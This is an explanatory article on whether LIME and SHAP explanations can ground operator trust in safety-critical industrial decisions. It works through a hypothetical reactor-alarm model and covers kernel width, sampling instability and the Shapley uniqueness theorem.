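# LIME and SHAP explanations as a basis for trust in safety-critical industrial decisions

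## The industrial decisions, the models behind them and what trust means

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) explain single predictions of machine-learning models by dividing each prediction among the model's inputs. If a model warns of trouble in a chemical reactor, the explanation is a short list of numbers showing how much the temperature, pressure and coolant flow each contributed to the warning. Operators and engineers in plants and factories use such lists to help judge whether to act on a fault alarm, a maintenance forecast or an inspection result.

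Where a wrong decision can injure people, three questions about these explanations need separate answers: whether the explanation is true of the model, whether the model is right about the plant, and whether the operator follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others, though people often treat them as the same question. For example, an explanation can accurately describe a model that is wrong about the plant, and an operator can ignore a good model even when it comes with a good explanation.

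### Three decisions

Many of the cases come from the process industry, which turns raw materials into products by recipe or formula and includes oil and gas, chemicals, paper, cement and food. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (2021) is a paper on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) by Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, most of them researchers at the automation company ABB. It describes how a plant runs largely by itself while production is steady, but the automation gives operators very little support during a start-up, a shutdown or an upset. Machine learning could help in those periods. In most uses, the model highlights or recommends something rather than controlling the plant, and a person remains responsible for the decision.

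Diagnosing a fault is the most urgent of these decisions. When the pressure or temperature in a reactor leaves its normal range, someone has to find out why, and a classifier (a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes) can propose a cause, such as a stuck valve or a loss of cooling. Process engineers and automation engineers often use such diagnoses on problems of quality or efficiency and have time to think, but the control-room operator often has only minutes. At T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Florida, the process operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem at 1:23 pm on 19 December 2007. The reactor burst at 1:33, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that insufficient cooling was the only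 credible cause.

A more recent accident unfolded over a similar length of time. The timeline in the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) starts at 2:39 pm on 12 November 2024, when a vent valve closed on a reactor making caramel colouring in Louisville, Kentucky. The reactor's image on the control screen turned red at 2:52, and the vessel ruptured at 2:57. Two employees died, three were seriously injured, and the damage came to about $30 million at the plant and $10 million in the neighbourhood. Machine learning is not part of the CSB's account of either accident, but any explanation meant for an operator in that position has to be usable within minutes.

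A single false alarm in the control room does much less harm, causing a needless shutdown or perhaps a spoiled batch. But repeated false alarms wear down the operator's attention. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), asks in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE found in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the excess of alarms made their response less effective. Even genuine alarms can overload operators in this way, and a classifier that adds false ones makes the problem worse.

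A model that forecasts pump failures uses vibration readings and other signals to estimate whether a pump will fail within a given period. The maintenance engineer decides what to do, usually with time to plan a repair around production. According to Kotriwala and colleagues, this engineer has the expertise to judge whether the model's output is correct. Operators and production schedulers use the same forecasts over shorter horizons. A missed failure causes an unplanned stop, while a false alarm disrupts production so that a crew can open up a healthy pump. The consequences can be much more serious if the pump carries coolant to a hot reaction. Employees at T2 told the CSB that the company did no preventive maintenance and ran its cooling components until they failed, so a maintenance problem could lead to a runaway reaction.

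The third kind of decision is whether to reject a defective part, which arises in the manufacturing of separate items. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the guidebook of the EXPLAIN Project, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, gives an example from electronics. An inspection operator at the end of the line passes or fails each product under time constraints, using set criteria and personal judgement. For smaller or simpler products, a computer-vision model flags possible defects in the camera image, and the operator makes the final decision. A false alarm sends a good circuit board to rework or scrap, while a missed defect reaches the customer. If the defective board goes into a brake controller or a pressure gauge, any resulting injury happens later and away from the factory.

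The relative harm of the two errors therefore varies from case to case. In the reactor, one missed fault can outweigh many false alarms. An explanation that makes operators more willing to dismiss alarms would prevent some needless shutdowns, but it would do more harm than good if it led them to dismiss even one true alarm.

### Scores, black boxes and attributions

A classifier normally produces a score for each class, often between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the input looks like that class. The plant chooses a threshold, and an alarm sounds when the score crosses it. A fault score of 0.90 can be read as a 90% probability only if about nine in ten situations with that score are real faults. Establishing this requires comparing the scores with what happened at the plant.

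The models that perform well in these tasks include deep neural networks, support vector machines (which separate classes by a boundary that can be highly curved) and random forests (large collections of decision trees whose outputs the model combines). Kotriwala and colleagues call all of them black-box models because they give almost no insight into how they produce their outputs. An engineer with access to such a model could print every number in it, but there would be too many for anyone to follow. A linear regression with a handful of terms is easier to understand because its coefficients show what each input does.

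A post hoc explanation is one computed after a model is trained, without changing the model. One common type, feature attribution, gives each input (or "feature") a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. The number is positive if the input raised the model's score and negative if it lowered it. LIME computes these numbers by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one near the case being explained. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total among players.

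*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME with an example in which a model predicts that a patient has the flu. A doctor can read the explanation in a few seconds. It lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

In such a list, a large number beside "pressure" means that the model's score depended heavily on the pressure reading. Readers can easily take it to mean that pressure caused the fault, which it does not show. The EXPLAIN Project met this difficulty with its own users, because operators think about causes and effects in the process, while measures of feature importance often rest on correlations.

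### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what people feel about a machine and what they do with it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, separated the two, and much later research follows them. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which can be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which here means an operator following a model's output rather than overruling it.

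Trust influences how much operators rely on a tool, but does not determine it. An operator may trust a diagnostic tool but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it because procedures require it. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator who reports more trust on a questionnaire will therefore not necessarily respond to an alarm differently.

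Trust in a machine can be too high or too low, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust.

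For behaviour, the corresponding standard is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers measure this. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. They also note that someone who accepts every suggestion from a highly accurate system will score well but is only complying, not judging which suggestions are correct. Suppose a fault classifier is right 95 times in 100. An operator who always obeys it is also right 95 times but catches none of its five errors.

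Ribeiro and colleagues drew a different distinction, between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The operator looking at a red screen has to decide whether to trust the prediction. Whether to trust the model is a question for the engineer who decides whether to install the classifier, usually months earlier. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed single explanations for the operator's decision and a selection of representative explanations for the engineer's.

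"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a faulty classifier trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. The explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection and shared its quirks, so the test could not expose the problem, but a person could see it in the explanation.

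An industrial version could be a fault classifier that has learned to recognise the settings one shift uses when it logs breakdowns. In such a case, a developer catches the error before deployment, with no emergency under way. The example is therefore good evidence that explanations can help people evaluate a model, but much weaker evidence that they help an operator decide how to respond to an alarm.

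Trust in a model must also be renewed, because plants change after the training data ends. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists process models that drift among the risks of putting AI into plant control. CISA, the US agency for critical infrastructure security, wrote the guidance with agencies from six other countries.

### The case for explanations

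The argument for showing attributions to operators goes back to a remark by Ribeiro and colleagues. People usually have prior knowledge of their field, and if they understand the reasoning behind a prediction they can use that knowledge to accept or reject it. Applied to a plant, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The operator knows the plant.
2. The explanation shows what the model used.
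3. So the operator can spot a prediction made for bad reasons.

The operator's knowledge helps only if it covers the situation that set off the alarm, and dangerous situations tend to be rare. The Louisville reactor had made the same product at least four times in the preceding month without trouble. On the day of the accident, the people in the control room were trying to work out why temperature and pressure were so high, and had not seen such behaviour before. The CSB established that the plant's management did not know the sugar ingredient could decompose in that way. The operator's knowledge must also be about the same things as the explanation. An operator who knows a reactor by its valves and gauges may have no opinion on whether the 14th frequency band of a vibration signal ought to matter.

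The claim that an explanation shows what the model used requires the explanation to be faithful, meaning that its numbers match what the model computes, at least for inputs close to the one in question. The explanation must also be stable, since an attribution that changes when someone recomputes it cannot be a reliable account of a model that has stayed the same. And the list of attributions must be short enough to read, which can conflict with faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that only a full description of the model is completely faithful to it, and that if the model is highly nonlinear even near one prediction, there may be no faithful explanation of the simple linear kind that LIME provides.

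The two premises together are not enough to establish the conclusion. Wrong predictions must also have attributions that strike a knowledgeable person as odd, and some will not. If a flow sensor sticks at a low reading, the model may raise a false alarm because coolant flow appears to be low, which is an excellent reason. Correct predictions must not look odd too often either, or the operator will overrule a model that has picked up a real pattern nobody had noticed. Even when the operator correctly spots a bad reason, this only removes the model's support for the prediction, and the predicted fault may still be there.

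Explanations also take time, and Kotriwala and colleagues distinguish the time it takes to compute one from the time it takes a person to understand it. In 2021, they knew of only one publication in the field that had measured how long people take.

### The reactor alarm example

A small invented model makes it possible to check explanations by hand. It has three inputs, each of which is either 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal. T is 1 if the reactor's temperature is high, P is 1 if its pressure is high, and F is 1 if the flow of coolant is low. The model computes its alarm score as follows:

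score = 0.10 + 0.10T + 0.10P + 0.60TF

The last term multiplies T by F, so it adds 0.60 when both are 1 and nothing otherwise. Low coolant flow therefore matters only when the temperature is high. The three inputs can combine in eight ways.

| Temperature high (T) | Pressure high (P) | Coolant flow low (F) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
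| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

If the plant sets its alarm threshold at 0.50, the alarm sounds only in the last two situations. The numbers are invented but have some basis in chemistry, because cooling matters most once a reaction like the one in the T2 process is hot. In that process, the reaction kept heating the mixture after the operator had turned off the heating system, and when the CSB tested the recipe, a second, far more violent reaction began above 390°F.

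A process engineer could still object to how the model represents the reactor. When coolant flow is low and everything else is normal, the model gives a score of 0.10, the same as when nothing is wrong. The engineer might want a warning then, before the temperature rises. An explanation that attributed none of the score to coolant flow in that situation would describe the model accurately, but it would not resolve the engineer's objection.

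When all three inputs are abnormal, the model's score is 0.90. An explanation that attributed most of this score to pressure would misdescribe the model, since pressure adds only 0.10 whatever the other inputs are. An explanation that cited temperature and coolant flow would describe the model accurately, but the alarm could still be wrong about the plant if the flow sensor had stuck. If an operator shut the reactor down, the actual flow would determine whether they had relied on the model appropriately.

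It is not obvious how much of the 0.90 to attribute to coolant flow alone. The 0.60 arises only when high temperature and low flow occur together, but a feature attribution has one number for temperature, one for flow and none for the pair. Any method that produces such attributions needs a rule for dividing the 0.60 between the two features.

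## Computing a LIME explanation

To divide the 0.60 between temperature and coolant flow, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the complex model's score for each, and fits a linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. This formula is called a local surrogate, and its coefficients are the feature attributions.

### Switching components off

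The developer first chooses the components that the explanation will list, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. Each component is either present (1) or absent (0). In a text, the components are words, and setting one to 0 deletes it. In an image, they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and setting one to 0 paints the patch grey. The model may use a different representation, such as numerical encodings of words, as long as the software can convert every combination of 1s and 0s back into an input the model accepts.

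This choice limits what an explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole image. The altered copies can also be unlike anything in the model's training data. In *LIME*, a master's thesis on fabric inspection, Pereira (2024) found that the altered images misled the defect-detection model, which made the explanations poor. To fix this, Pereira compared different backgrounds for the switched-off patches.

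Next, LIME draws N samples. For each one, the original version randomly picks how many components to keep, then which ones. The model scores every sample, which takes up most of the computing time. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception network, an image classifier, took about ten minutes, twice as long as the control room in Louisville had between the red screen and the rupture. Hardware has improved since 2016, but Pereira still listed slowness as an obstacle to using LIME in real time on a fabric line.

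### Weights, loss and penalty

Each sample receives a weight that falls with its distance from the original input:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is the altered copy and D(x, z) is the distance between them. The function π is the kernel and σ is its width. A copy identical to the original has a weight of 1, and the weight drops towards 0 as the distance grows, more quickly when σ is small. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images.

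LIME then measures how badly a candidate surrogate fits the weighted samples:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The complex model is f, and f(z) is its score for the copy z. The surrogate g takes as input z′, the list of ones and zeros that records which components of the copy are on. The sum runs over all the samples. Squaring the differences penalises large errors more heavily than small ones, and the weights make errors near the original input count most.

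The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate with the best combination of fit and simplicity:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

G is the family of allowed surrogates, here linear formulas, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero if the formula uses at most K components and to infinity if it uses more, so K is the maximum length of the list. Testing every set of K components would take too long, so they choose the components with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. They then refit the chosen components by weighted least squares.

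### The reactor alarm by hand

The reactor alarm has only three inputs, so it is possible to use all eight on/off combinations once each instead of sampling, and to skip both the limit K and any other penalty. The prediction to explain is the score of 0.90 when temperature, pressure and coolant flow are all abnormal. "On" means that an input keeps its abnormal value, and "off" returns it to normal. If D² is the number of inputs switched off and σ² = 1, the weights are 1 with nothing off, 0.37 with one input off, 0.14 with two off and 0.05 with all three off. The weighted least-squares fit is:

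surrogate score = −0.22 + 0.54T + 0.10P + 0.44F

| Inputs still abnormal | Weight | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, P, F | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| T, F | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| T, P | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| P, F | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| T | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| P | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| F | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| none | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.22 |

The surrogate gives 0.86 at the alarm, where the model gives 0.90. It gives −0.22, a score the model never produces, when everything is normal, but that combination has so little weight that the error hardly affects the fit.

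The 0.44 for coolant flow is the 0.60 that low flow adds at high temperature, multiplied by the weighted share of combinations in which the temperature is high. With these weights, that share is 73%. Temperature gets the same 0.44 for its joint effect with low flow, plus the 0.10 it adds by itself.

Changing the kernel width changes the share, and so changes the explanation:

| Kernel | Temperature | Coolant flow | Pressure | Intercept | Surrogate's score at the alarm |
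|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| σ² = 1 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| Very wide | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.75 |

The weight on coolant flow doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 with no change in the model or the alarm. Both weights are valid, but they describe different effects. With a very narrow kernel, the weight is how far the score would fall if one input returned to normal while the others stayed abnormal. Restoring the flow would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.30, so the weight is 0.60. With a very wide kernel, the weight is 0.30 because it averages the effect of flow over all the combinations, including the half in which the temperature is normal and flow makes no difference.

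An operator about to restore the coolant would probably want the narrow kernel's number. But suppose a different model raises an alarm when either of two redundant sensors reads high, and both do. Returning one sensor to normal leaves the alarm on, so a very narrow kernel gives both sensors a weight of zero, while a very wide one gives each half the credit.

A close fit does not make a surrogate reliable either. With the very narrow kernel, the surrogate reproduces the 0.90 exactly but gives −0.50 when the whole reactor is normal. According to the documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, a surrogate can score well just because the generated data are too easy or because the area given any weight is too small to be interesting.

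### How the software treats tables of numbers

Most plant data are columns of numbers, and it is not obvious what switching off a temperature of 212°C should mean. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives mathematically what the widely used Python package computes on such data with its default settings.

The package sorts each column of the training data into four bins with about a quarter of the readings in each, so the explanation refers to ranges, such as a temperature above 190°C raising the score. To make a sample, the package picks one of the four bins at random for each column and draws a value inside that bin from a bell-shaped distribution based on the training data. A component is on if the sampled value lands in the same bin as the original reading. By default the package draws 5,000 samples and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks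 the coefficients, but the effect is negligible with that many samples and a reasonable kernel width.

An "on" component keeps only the range of the reading that set off the alarm, not the reading itself. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that any two inputs whose readings all fall into the same bins receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the top bin starts at 190°C, a reactor at 191°C and one at 240°C can have identical explanations even though the model scores them very differently. Two nearly equal readings on opposite sides of a bin boundary can have quite different explanations. The proof covers only readings within the range of the training data, and a runaway reaction may produce readings well beyond it.

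The package also draws each column independently. Temperature and pressure may rise together in all of the plant's records, but many samples will combine high temperatures with low pressures. The surrogate's coefficients then depend partly on how the model scores situations that cannot occur.

For categorical columns, by contrast, the LIME package draws values in proportion to how often they occur in the training data, according to its documentation. This matters for alarms because abnormal values are rare. Suppose an engineer declares the three reactor inputs as categorical, and each was abnormal in 5% of the training records. With the package's default kernel width, the expected weights at the same alarm are 0.14 for temperature, 0.10 for pressure and 0.04 for coolant flow, and the surrogate gives 0.38 where the model gives 0.90. Few samples have a high temperature, so coolant flow makes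 no difference in nearly all samples. An operator reading these weights would check the pressure before the coolant.

In the source file *lime tabular*, the default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Garreau and von Luxburg give a formula that produces a width about 15% larger. They also write the kernel as exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is the width, so σ² in the original paper's notation corresponds to 2ν². Anyone comparing LIME results from two pieces of software has to check both details.

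### Choosing the kernel width

A poor choice of the width ν can hide an input even when the model is linear and the right answer is obvious. Garreau and von Luxburg found this in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) using a model that had ten inputs but used only two, multiplying one by 10 and the other by −10. With ν = 1, LIME gave these two inputs coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 and correctly gave the other eight coefficients of almost zero. With ν = 0.53, the second input's coefficient was almost zero as well.

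That analysis measured distance between the readings, whereas the package only counts how many readings fall in a different bin. For the package's distance, Garreau and von Luxburg later proved that the width has no effect on the coefficients for a linear model. The number of bins can still matter, however. In one experiment with training data spread evenly between −10 and 10, they changed the number of bins from four to five, and every coefficient fell to nearly zero because the input now lay in a middle bin whose average matched the average of the others. For a nonlinear model trained on wine data, changing the width reversed the sign of a coefficient, so the same reading counted for the prediction at one width and against it at another.

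They advise using a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They measured how well each surrogate's classifications matched the model's within a small sphere around the input, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On a credit dataset, LIME averaged 0.67 with the default width and 0.70 with a narrower one. On a tennis dataset, narrowing the kernel lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.83. The surrogates often followed the overall shape of the model's decision boundary rather than the part nearest the input.

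Laugel and colleagues traced this to LIME's samples, which are drawn from the whole range of the data and only afterwards weighted by closeness. They proposed sampling around the nearest point where the model's classification changes instead. This raised the averages to 0.85 on the credit data and 0.98 on the tennis data. Their method suits a fault alarm quite well, since the operator wants to know what separates this situation from one without an alarm. But the coefficients then describe the model's behaviour at the edge of the alarm region rather than at the current readings.

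The two sets of findings are compatible, because a wide kernel gives steady coefficients that average over situations far from the one being explained, while a narrow kernel leaves too few useful samples. In the package, a very narrow kernel would not reproduce the 0.70 and 0.60 of the reactor example, because the weights become so small that the ridge penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled rule for choosing the width, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still describes the choice as difficult, especially with many inputs.

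One practical response is to compute the explanation at several widths. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues did this for one input in *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), and one coefficient changed from negative to positive as the neighbourhood grew. An engineer who sees such a change knows to tell the operator which neighbourhood any coefficient for that input describes.

### The original test of faithfulness

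Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words each prediction relied on. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They limited the models to at most ten words for any one review. LIME then listed ten words for each test review, using 15,000 samples. On average, its lists contained over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

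"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, compares it with a simpler procedure that removes one word at a time. The simpler procedure did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing, just as with the two redundant sensors. LIME has an advantage here because it removes several words at once.

The test measured only whether the right words were on the list, not whether their weights were right, which is the harder part for the reactor alarm. The explanations at all three kernel widths list temperature, coolant flow and pressure, so all three would score 100%, even though their weights for coolant flow differ by a factor of two. The tested models were also sparse by design. A fault classifier that combines 50 correlated sensor signals doesn't rely on a short list of inputs that an explanation could recover.

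### Differences between runs

Three inputs have only eight combinations, so there is no need to sample, but 20 inputs have 1,048,576, and 5,000 samples cover less than 0.5% of them. If an engineer runs LIME again on the same alarm, it draws different samples and may return different weights.

The kernel weighting limits the influence of distant samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of it. However, the weighting also means that fewer samples count, so the fit depends more on which ones happen to be close. Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis supports the robustness claim only for large samples. The coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, but halving the remaining error takes roughly four times as many queries. These values still depend on the kernel width and the bins, so more sampling cannot correct a bad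 choice of either.

Later work treats the variation as a serious weakness. *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism in the literature. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) notes that a person who sees an explanation change cannot tell whether the change comes from the explanation method or from the model. An engineer could therefore reject a sound classifier because of noise in LIME.

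The size of the variation depends on the task. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten explanations for each of 100 images, with the patches fixed and only the samples changing. Agreement on the ranking of the ten most important patches, measured by Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is complete agreement), averaged 0.889 for standard LIME. That is better than the general criticism suggests, though some patches can still swap places. Two variants that make the samples more natural, by filling the removed patches with realistic image content instead of a flat colour, were less repeatable, scoring 0.852 and 0.723. For scanned documents, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses a similar measure, the average rank correlation between every pair of runs.

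The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Every run then gives the same explanation, which is useful for keeping records. However, the explanation is no more accurate, since a different seed would still give a different one, and the operator can no longer see this variation by repeating the run.

Repeating the calculation and showing the spread is more informative. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates for each neighbourhood size, each on 200 newly sampled points, and plotted the average coefficient with its standard deviation. Far fewer repetitions may be enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability measure for LIME changed little with the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs made the inputs look more clearly separated than they were. If one explanation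 takes three seconds, 100 take five minutes, which is practical for a maintenance engineer planning a repair but too slow for an operator inspecting circuit boards.

Other remedies change how LIME chooses its samples. *Green LIME* replaces random draws with samples chosen, using the statistical theory of experimental design, to give the most information about the coefficients. This also addresses the computing time needed to query the model thousands of times. Stratified sampling keeps some randomness but fixes how many samples have few, some or most of their components switched off. Both approaches reduce the noise in LIME's estimates, but the engineer must still choose a kernel width that makes those estimates useful.

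### Choosing which predictions to show

An engineer deciding whether to install a fault classifier may have thousands of its past predictions and time to read perhaps ten explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure called submodular pick to choose them. It first computes a LIME explanation for every prediction and puts the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, in a table W with a row for each prediction and a column for each input. It then gives each input j an overall importance:

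I(j) = √(Σ W(i, j)), summed over all predictions i

The coverage of a set of predictions is the total importance of the inputs that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each input counts only once, however many explanations include it, so near-duplicates add nothing to the coverage. The procedure searches for the set of at most B predictions with the highest coverage, where B is the number the engineer has time to read.

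Suppose the explanations of two past alarms each give a weight of 1 to temperature and 1 to coolant flow, and the explanation of a third gives a weight of 1 to vibration. Temperature and flow then each have an importance of 1.41, and vibration has an importance of 1. The first choice is one of the two temperature-and-flow alarms, with a coverage of 2.83. The other would add no coverage, so the second choice is the vibration alarm.

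Finding the best set exactly becomes impractical with many predictions, so submodular pick builds the set one prediction at a time, each time adding the one that raises coverage most. Coverage has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, which guarantees that this procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In tests, simulated users had to pick the better of two classifiers with nearly equal validation accuracy. When they saw only a few explanations, submodular pick did much better than a random choice of predictions. It also did better in experiments with people.

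The importance formula gives a low score to an input that matters in only one of 10,000 predictions. If B is small, the procedure may never show that input, even if the prediction was the only one about a loss of cooling. This is a drawback for a hazardous plant, but an engineer can avoid it by running the procedure separately on the alarms with the worst possible consequences. Importance is also hard to measure across different images, because patch 14 in one photograph of a circuit board may not show the same part as patch 14 in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left this problem open.

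## Computing a SHAP explanation and choosing its reference data

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It requires the developer to choose what replaces an input that the method treats as absent. SHAP has no kernel width, but this choice can change its explanations as much as the kernel width changes LIME's.

### The Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating the inputs as players in a game and the prediction as the total they share. A coalition is a set of inputs that are present, meaning that they keep their actual readings, while all the others are absent. If v(S) is the model's output for the coalition S, the Shapley value of input i is:

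φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in coalition S, and the sum runs over every coalition that does not contain i. The first bracket is a weight equal to the fraction of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins S. The Shapley value of an input is therefore the average change in the output when it joins, if the inputs join one at a time in random order.

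The reactor alarm has three inputs, so they can be added in only six orders. Suppose an absent input takes its normal value. The score starts at the base value of 0.10, with every input absent, and ends at 0.90, with all three present.

| Order of joining | Temperature adds | Pressure adds | Coolant flow adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, P, F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| T, F, P | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| P, T, F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
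| P, F, T | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| F, T, P | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| F, P, T | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In each order, SHAP credits the 0.60 that temperature and coolant flow produce together to whichever of the two is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets 0.30. Temperature also gets the 0.10 it adds by itself. The base value and the three attributions add up to 0.90.

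LIME gave the same three weights with a very wide kernel, although its surrogate then scored the alarm at 0.75. The weights agree only because the model has no effect that needs all three inputs at once. If it had one, the Shapley value would give each input a third of that effect, and this version of LIME would give each a quarter.

### Attributions and the effect of a change

An operator could misread the 0.30 for coolant flow as the effect of restoring the coolant and expect the score to fall from 0.90 to 0.60, which is still above the alarm threshold of 0.50. Restoring the coolant would actually lower the score by 0.60 and stop the alarm. LIME gave coolant flow this same weight of 0.60 with a very narrow kernel. The SHAP attribution is half the drop because it also averages over orders that add flow while the temperature is still normal.

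The same thing happens with temperature, which has an attribution of 0.40 although returning it to normal would lower the score by 0.70. The attribution and the effect agree only for pressure, which acts independently of the other inputs. The three separate effects add up to 1.40, more than the 0.80 to be divided among the inputs, so no method could report all three and still have its numbers sum to the prediction.

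The software can compute the effect of a change by querying the model once more, but this is still only the effect on the score. In the real reactor, restoring the coolant would also lower the temperature after a while, so more than one input would change.

### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee argue for the Shapley value by asking what any division of a prediction ought to satisfy. They list these properties:

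- Local accuracy: the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an input that is missing from the case itself gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution does not fall.

LIME with σ² = 1 fails on local accuracy, since its surrogate gave 0.86 for an alarm the model scored at 0.90. Consistency matters when an engineer compares two versions of a model. If retraining raised the joint effect of temperature and flow from 0.60 to 0.70, the Shapley value for flow would rise from 0.30 to 0.35. A method that gave flow a lower value after retraining would mislead the engineer into thinking the new model depends less on flow.

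According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with all three properties. They rely on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition must get the same attribution. In their 2016 workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, they listed symmetry as an assumption. A year later they dropped it, claiming that consistency implies it.

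*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, shows that the three properties do not single out Shapley values. Its counterexample is short enough to check by hand. The method removes the inputs in one fixed order and credits each with the drop in the score. If temperature goes first, then pressure, then flow, temperature gets 0.70, pressure 0.10 and flow nothing. This method has all three properties, yet it gives the whole joint effect to temperature only because temperature comes first.

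Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley value is unique if symmetry is restored as an assumption and if consistency and symmetry apply only to inputs that are present. Restoring symmetry doesn't change SHAP's results, because Shapley values already satisfy it. It does slightly weaken the argument for them, because the even split of the 0.60 now rests on an assumption that an engineer might question. The thesis also corrects the weights in the formula printed in the 2017 theorem, so software that copied the printed formula would use the wrong weights.

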